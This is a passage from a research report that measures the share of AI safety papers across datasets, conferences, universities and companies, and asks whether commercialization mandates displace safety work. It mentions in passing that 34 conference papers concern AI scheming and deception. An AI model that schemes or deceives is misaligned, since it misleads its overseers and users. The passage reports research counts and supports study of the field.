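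Comparisons between ETO's editions are also risky. By ETO's percentages, about 13,500 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had American authors. In the latest edition, which covers 2019 to 2024, the number fell to 11,829, though it should have risen because American output was growing. A data revision probably explains the drop, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information on authors' affiliations. The apparent rise in safety's share from 2% to 3% may therefore be partly due to better data.

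### Safety papers at the leading conferences

A 2026 project covered only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the most important machine learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019 as AI safety.

| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
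| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The missing NeurIPS papers probably make little difference to the 2026 share, because safety's share has been similar at all three conferences.

This project defined safety much more narrowly than ETO did. It counted work on subjects such as alignment, interpretability, and attacks on advanced models as safety. It put fairness in a separate category, and papers on truthfulness, general reliability, and methods for explaining a model's decisions in another.

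*Whose Safety?* found nearly the same trend using a similarly narrow definition of safety. Across 69,290 papers at ten conferences, the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two projects covered many of the same papers and both used DeepSeek models, which may make the same mistakes.

However, *Whose Safety?* also checked its labels with a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when deciding which were worth a closer look, and on 85% when judging whether safety or ethics was important enough in a paper to count. One of the researchers then reviewed 131 disputed labels and agreed with the original model on 96. Errors of this size could shift the share in any one year, but they are very unlikely to have created a 13-fold rise.

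A broader count shows no such rise in share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. The number at six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share of all papers at the four general conferences stayed at about 8%.

Safety may therefore have grown partly at the expense of neighbouring subjects such as fairness. *Whose Safety?* gives some support for this, since ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at the general machine-learning and language conferences in 2025. But across all ten conferences ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, so ethics and safety together rose from about 5% of papers to more than 12%. The keyword search may have missed newer safety papers that use different terms.

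The conference figures include papers by companies. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper had authors from more than one of these companies, the three would have contributed to only about a tenth of the total, so most of the growth came from elsewhere.

Few of the papers were about the most alarming risks. Only 55 dealt mainly with evaluating dangerous abilities, 34 with scheming and deception, and 3 with biological risks. Evaluators and companies often publish such work in reports, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

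### Universities compared with companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares six leading American universities with five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers 9,439 of their papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "benchmarking", then used a language model to check which papers were about safety and reliability. This left 1,178 papers. Its definition of safety and reliability research covers a system's whole life, before and after release, and includes privacy, policy and some tests of ordinary performance.

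By one calculation, safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. Each organisation gets credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so if two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper.

The raw numbers in their main table give the same ranking, but the table is easy to misread. It lists 795 safety papers and 6,104 "all generative AI" papers for universities, and 383 and 2,157 for companies. These four numbers add up to 9,439, so the "all" row must leave out the safety papers, and calculating safety's share requires adding them back.

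| Calculation | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers divided by the "all" row | 795 / 6,104 = 13.0% | 383 / 2,157 = 17.8% |
| Safety papers divided by the true total | 795 / 6,899 = 11.5% | 383 / 2,540 = 15.1% |
| True total, adjusted for authorship | 438 / 3,578 = 12.2% | 255 / 1,527 = 16.7% |

Companies lead in every row, although universities wrote about twice as many safety papers in total. This is evidence against the view that commercial aims always drive out safety research. But these companies build the most advanced models and have their own reasons to study them, so we can infer little from this result about a university lab that must find corporate funding.

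The companies' lead over the universities also depends partly on Anthropic and OpenAI, which have 62 and 64 papers after the adjustment for authorship. If every Anthropic paper were about safety, the safety share for the other four companies would still be 13.2%, slightly above the universities' share. If every OpenAI paper were also about safety, the share for the remaining three companies would be only 9.2%.

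Secrecy could also make companies look more focused on safety than they are. Suppose a company writes 100 papers, 15 of them on safety, and withholds 40 of the others because they would help its rivals. Safety's share of its published work rises from 15% to 25%, although the company has done no more safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cited reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

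### Why the estimates differ

| Count | Papers covered | Definition of safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2019 to 2024 | Broad, including bias and explainability | About 3% |
| Three leading conferences | Accepted papers, 2019 to 2026 | Narrow, mainly advanced models | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 organisations, 2020 to March 2025 | Broad, including privacy, policy and some performance tests | 12% at universities, 16% at companies |

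Much of the gap between the ETO and conference figures comes from the different years they cover. From 2019 to 2024, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. This is lower than ETO's 3% for the same years, as expected from the conference count's narrower definition. The overall conference figure looks high only because it includes 2025 and 2026, when safety research was growing fastest.

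The share also depends on which papers are counted. About 10% of the AI articles in ETO's data concern medicine, and many of these only use AI to solve a medical problem. Strauss and colleagues left out most such work by looking only at generative AI, where questions about harmful or unreliable answers come up often. They also chose 11 organisations known for their AI research. Their 12% is therefore a poor guide to the share at an ordinary computer science department.

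Even small changes to what counts as safety research affect its measured share of papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) identifies 6,442 papers on safety or ethics in a search of 102,329 conference papers. Based on their keywords, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics, and 609 about both. Counting only the first group gives 2.8% of all papers, while counting all three gives 6.3%.

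### Mila's papers and who paid for safety research

The three-conference project also checked papers for links to a chosen list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It credited each paper to the organisation that seemed to have led the work. MATS, a research training programme, had the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42).

Mila's count is probably too high compared with DeepMind's. The project credited a company with a paper only if the company's own authors had led it, but it was more lenient with other organisations, so it credited Mila with some papers that Mila researchers had only co-written or mentored. DeepMind's count is 107 if it includes every paper with at least one DeepMind author.

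The ranking also covers only organisations on the project's list. In ETO's much broader count, Carnegie Mellon University had 646 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and Tsinghua University 588. Mila's 46 papers show that a public AI institute with commercialization targets can be an important source of safety research. But the count does not measure how safety's share of Mila's work changed after those targets began, or how many safety papers it would have produced without them.

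The project found 120 safety papers that credited Open Philanthropy, far more than any other philanthropic funder. Ten credited the Long-Term Future Fund and eight credited the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's influence may be larger than these counts suggest, because academics funded through the NSF programme it supported might name only NSF.

Still, 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. Of the 2,300 papers whose full text the project could read, about 600 had a confirmed link to any organisation or funder on its list. In 2019 five out of nine papers had such a link, but by 2026 only 150 out of 954 did. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from researchers outside the specialist safety organisations.

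Many of the researchers probably work at universities and rely on ordinary public grants, but the project did not report how many papers had public funding or how much of that funding came with a commercialization mandate.

### Which safety questions companies study

Strauss and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on which topics a mandate might push safety research toward. Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, work that mostly takes place before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities.

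They also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to particular risks and uses. The table below shows some of their counts as rates because the universities published more papers overall.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 | Share of these papers that were about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 14.8 | 5.9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 14.8 | 5.2 | 38% |
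| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 | 18% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 7.8 | 15.7 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4.5 | 3.9 | 38% |

Relative to their size, universities did more work than companies on medicine, misinformation and finance. But only about a quarter of the medical papers were about safety, so the difference in medical safety research is based on very few papers. Companies did twice as much work on hallucinations, in which a model invents facts. This makes commercial sense, because customers notice when a chatbot gets things wrong.

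The gaps in behavioural research are more worrying. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from companies or universities on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them. Companies have an obvious reason to avoid these subjects. Academics may have lacked data on long-term use, which a company partner could supply but would have good reason to withhold.

These figures compare companies with universities at one stage in the field's history and do not track any lab before and after it took on a commercialization mandate. They are also rather old, since the papers end in March 2025. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives only partly. They think researchers also focused more on the model itself than on its everyday use because of a long-standing concern with human extinction.

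*Whose Safety?* found the same emphasis at conferences where academics publish heavily. Only 0.8% of safety papers used evidence from systems in use, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers, and only 0.4% audited a system, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers. A lab could therefore move from studying bias in hiring software to studying attacks on chatbots because the field has changed, without any pressure from a company.

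If a mandate redirects research, it may do so mainly through hiring. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-authorships were between people in the same group, such as safety or ethics. Only about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics. A director who wants more work on model security will probably find it easier to hire someone new than to persuade an expert on discrimination to switch.

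### Capability research with a safety label

Some of the growth may also come from researchers who describe ordinary improvements to AI as safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Safetywashing* by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests, with the models' general abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning.

Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability and the amount of training compute. A larger model might do better on such a test only because its reading comprehension is better. Its developer could then present the higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They suggest defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general improvements in ability.

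This matters for paper counts because 94% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* relied on automated measurements. Software that uses only a title and abstract can't determine whether a better score came from a safer design or a more capable model. *Whose Safety?* tried to limit the problem by putting general reliability improvements in a separate category. ETO's rules also make an article less likely to count as safety research if its main evidence is a better benchmark score.

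Research closely linked to AI systems' ability can still be useful for safety. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes because it knows more medicine is safer for patients. But such work makes displacement harder to measure, because the developer would have done it without any interest in safety.

Alignment training is especially hard to classify. It accounts for 457 of the 2,328 papers in the three-conference count, and much of it teaches models to behave as their users and developers want. A company can sell a model that follows instructions better, but the same training may also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

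A commercialization mandate could encourage labs to relabel their research, so the number of safety papers could change even if the research didn't. A lab that needs company income might call a safety project "quality assurance", while one that wants a safety grant might call a product improvement "trustworthy AI". Changes in government language, such as NIST's decision to drop "safety" from its consortium's name, could also lead academics to describe the same research differently.

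### Why growth does not rule out displacement

The rapid growth of safety research makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Canada's national AI institutes took on commercialization targets in 2021, just before safety papers became much more common everywhere. Their safety output could have grown several-fold even if the targets had slowed its growth.

A better test compares an institute that has a mandate with similar labs that don't. Suppose safety made up 1% of the institute's papers before the mandate and 6% afterwards, while at the other labs it rose from 1% to 8% over the same years. The estimated effect is:

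effect = (institute after − institute before) − (other labs after − other labs before)

effect = (6% − 1%) − (8% − 1%) = −2 percentage points

The institute's safety share grew sixfold but ended two percentage points lower than it would have if it had followed the same trend as the other labs. This comparison is a difference-in-differences estimate, similar to the event study that Babina and colleagues used to study cuts in federal funding.

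As in that study, both groups must have been on similar paths apart from the mandate, which is a demanding assumption for Mila because few labs have a founder as concerned about AI risk as Yoshua Bengio. Nothing else that affects safety research, such as a new safety grant or the departure of a team to LawZero, should have changed in only one group. The mandate must also not affect the other labs. If safety researchers leave the institute because of its mandate and join those labs, the gap between the groups widens, and the test exaggerates the loss to the field.

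Starting points also matter when growth is this fast. If safety research rises from 2% to 12% of an institute's output and from 1% to 8% at other labs, the institute gains more percentage points (10 versus 7), but its share grows sixfold and theirs eightfold. To say whether the mandate helped or hurt, researchers would first have to decide which measure of growth they would expect to be equal without it.

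A lower share of safety papers also does not prove that the mandate displaced safety research. In the original example, suppose the institute and a similar lab each published 200 papers a year before the mandate, including two on safety. Afterwards, the institute publishes 400 papers a year and the other lab publishes 300.

| | Papers before | Safety papers before | Papers after | Safety papers after |
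|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute with a mandate | 200 | 2 (1%) | 400 | 24 (6%) |
| Similar lab without one | 200 | 2 (1%) | 300 | 24 (8%) |

Both now publish 24 safety papers, so the mandate has diluted safety research but not displaced it. A proper test therefore needs the number of safety papers as well as the percentages, and preferably also the number of researchers and the time they spend on safety.

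ETO's country figures allow a very rough version of this comparison. From 2019 to 2024, Canada's safety articles grew by 137% and its AI articles by 43%, so safety's share of AI articles rose by about 66%. That share rose by 67% in Germany, 48% in Britain and 23% in the United States. It rose by 88% in France, which has required co-funding from companies since its 2018 call.

There is no obvious sign in these numbers that commercialization mandates held back safety research, but there could easily be an effect that they don't reveal. The institutes produce only part of each country's research, and Canada's targets began partway through the period. Germany also has commercial requirements, since Fraunhofer's institutes must earn most of their own budgets.

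At a single institute, small numbers of papers make the result even less certain. Suppose the institute in the example published only 100 papers in each period, so its safety papers rose from one to six. If the comparison group is large enough for its own random error to be negligible, a standard approximation for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(before × (1 − before) / papers before + after × (1 − after) / papers after)

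With shares of 1% and 6%, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of seven points to a gain of three. With 1,000 papers in each period, the margin would be 1.6 points, and the effect would be a loss of between 0.4 and 3.6 points.

Even that is optimistic, because the formula treats each paper as independent. One productive team may write most of an institute's safety papers, so one professor's arrival or departure can change the total. Classification errors add uncertainty. Mila's 46 safety papers at the three conferences average fewer than six a year, so a gap of two or three papers in a given year could easily be due to chance.
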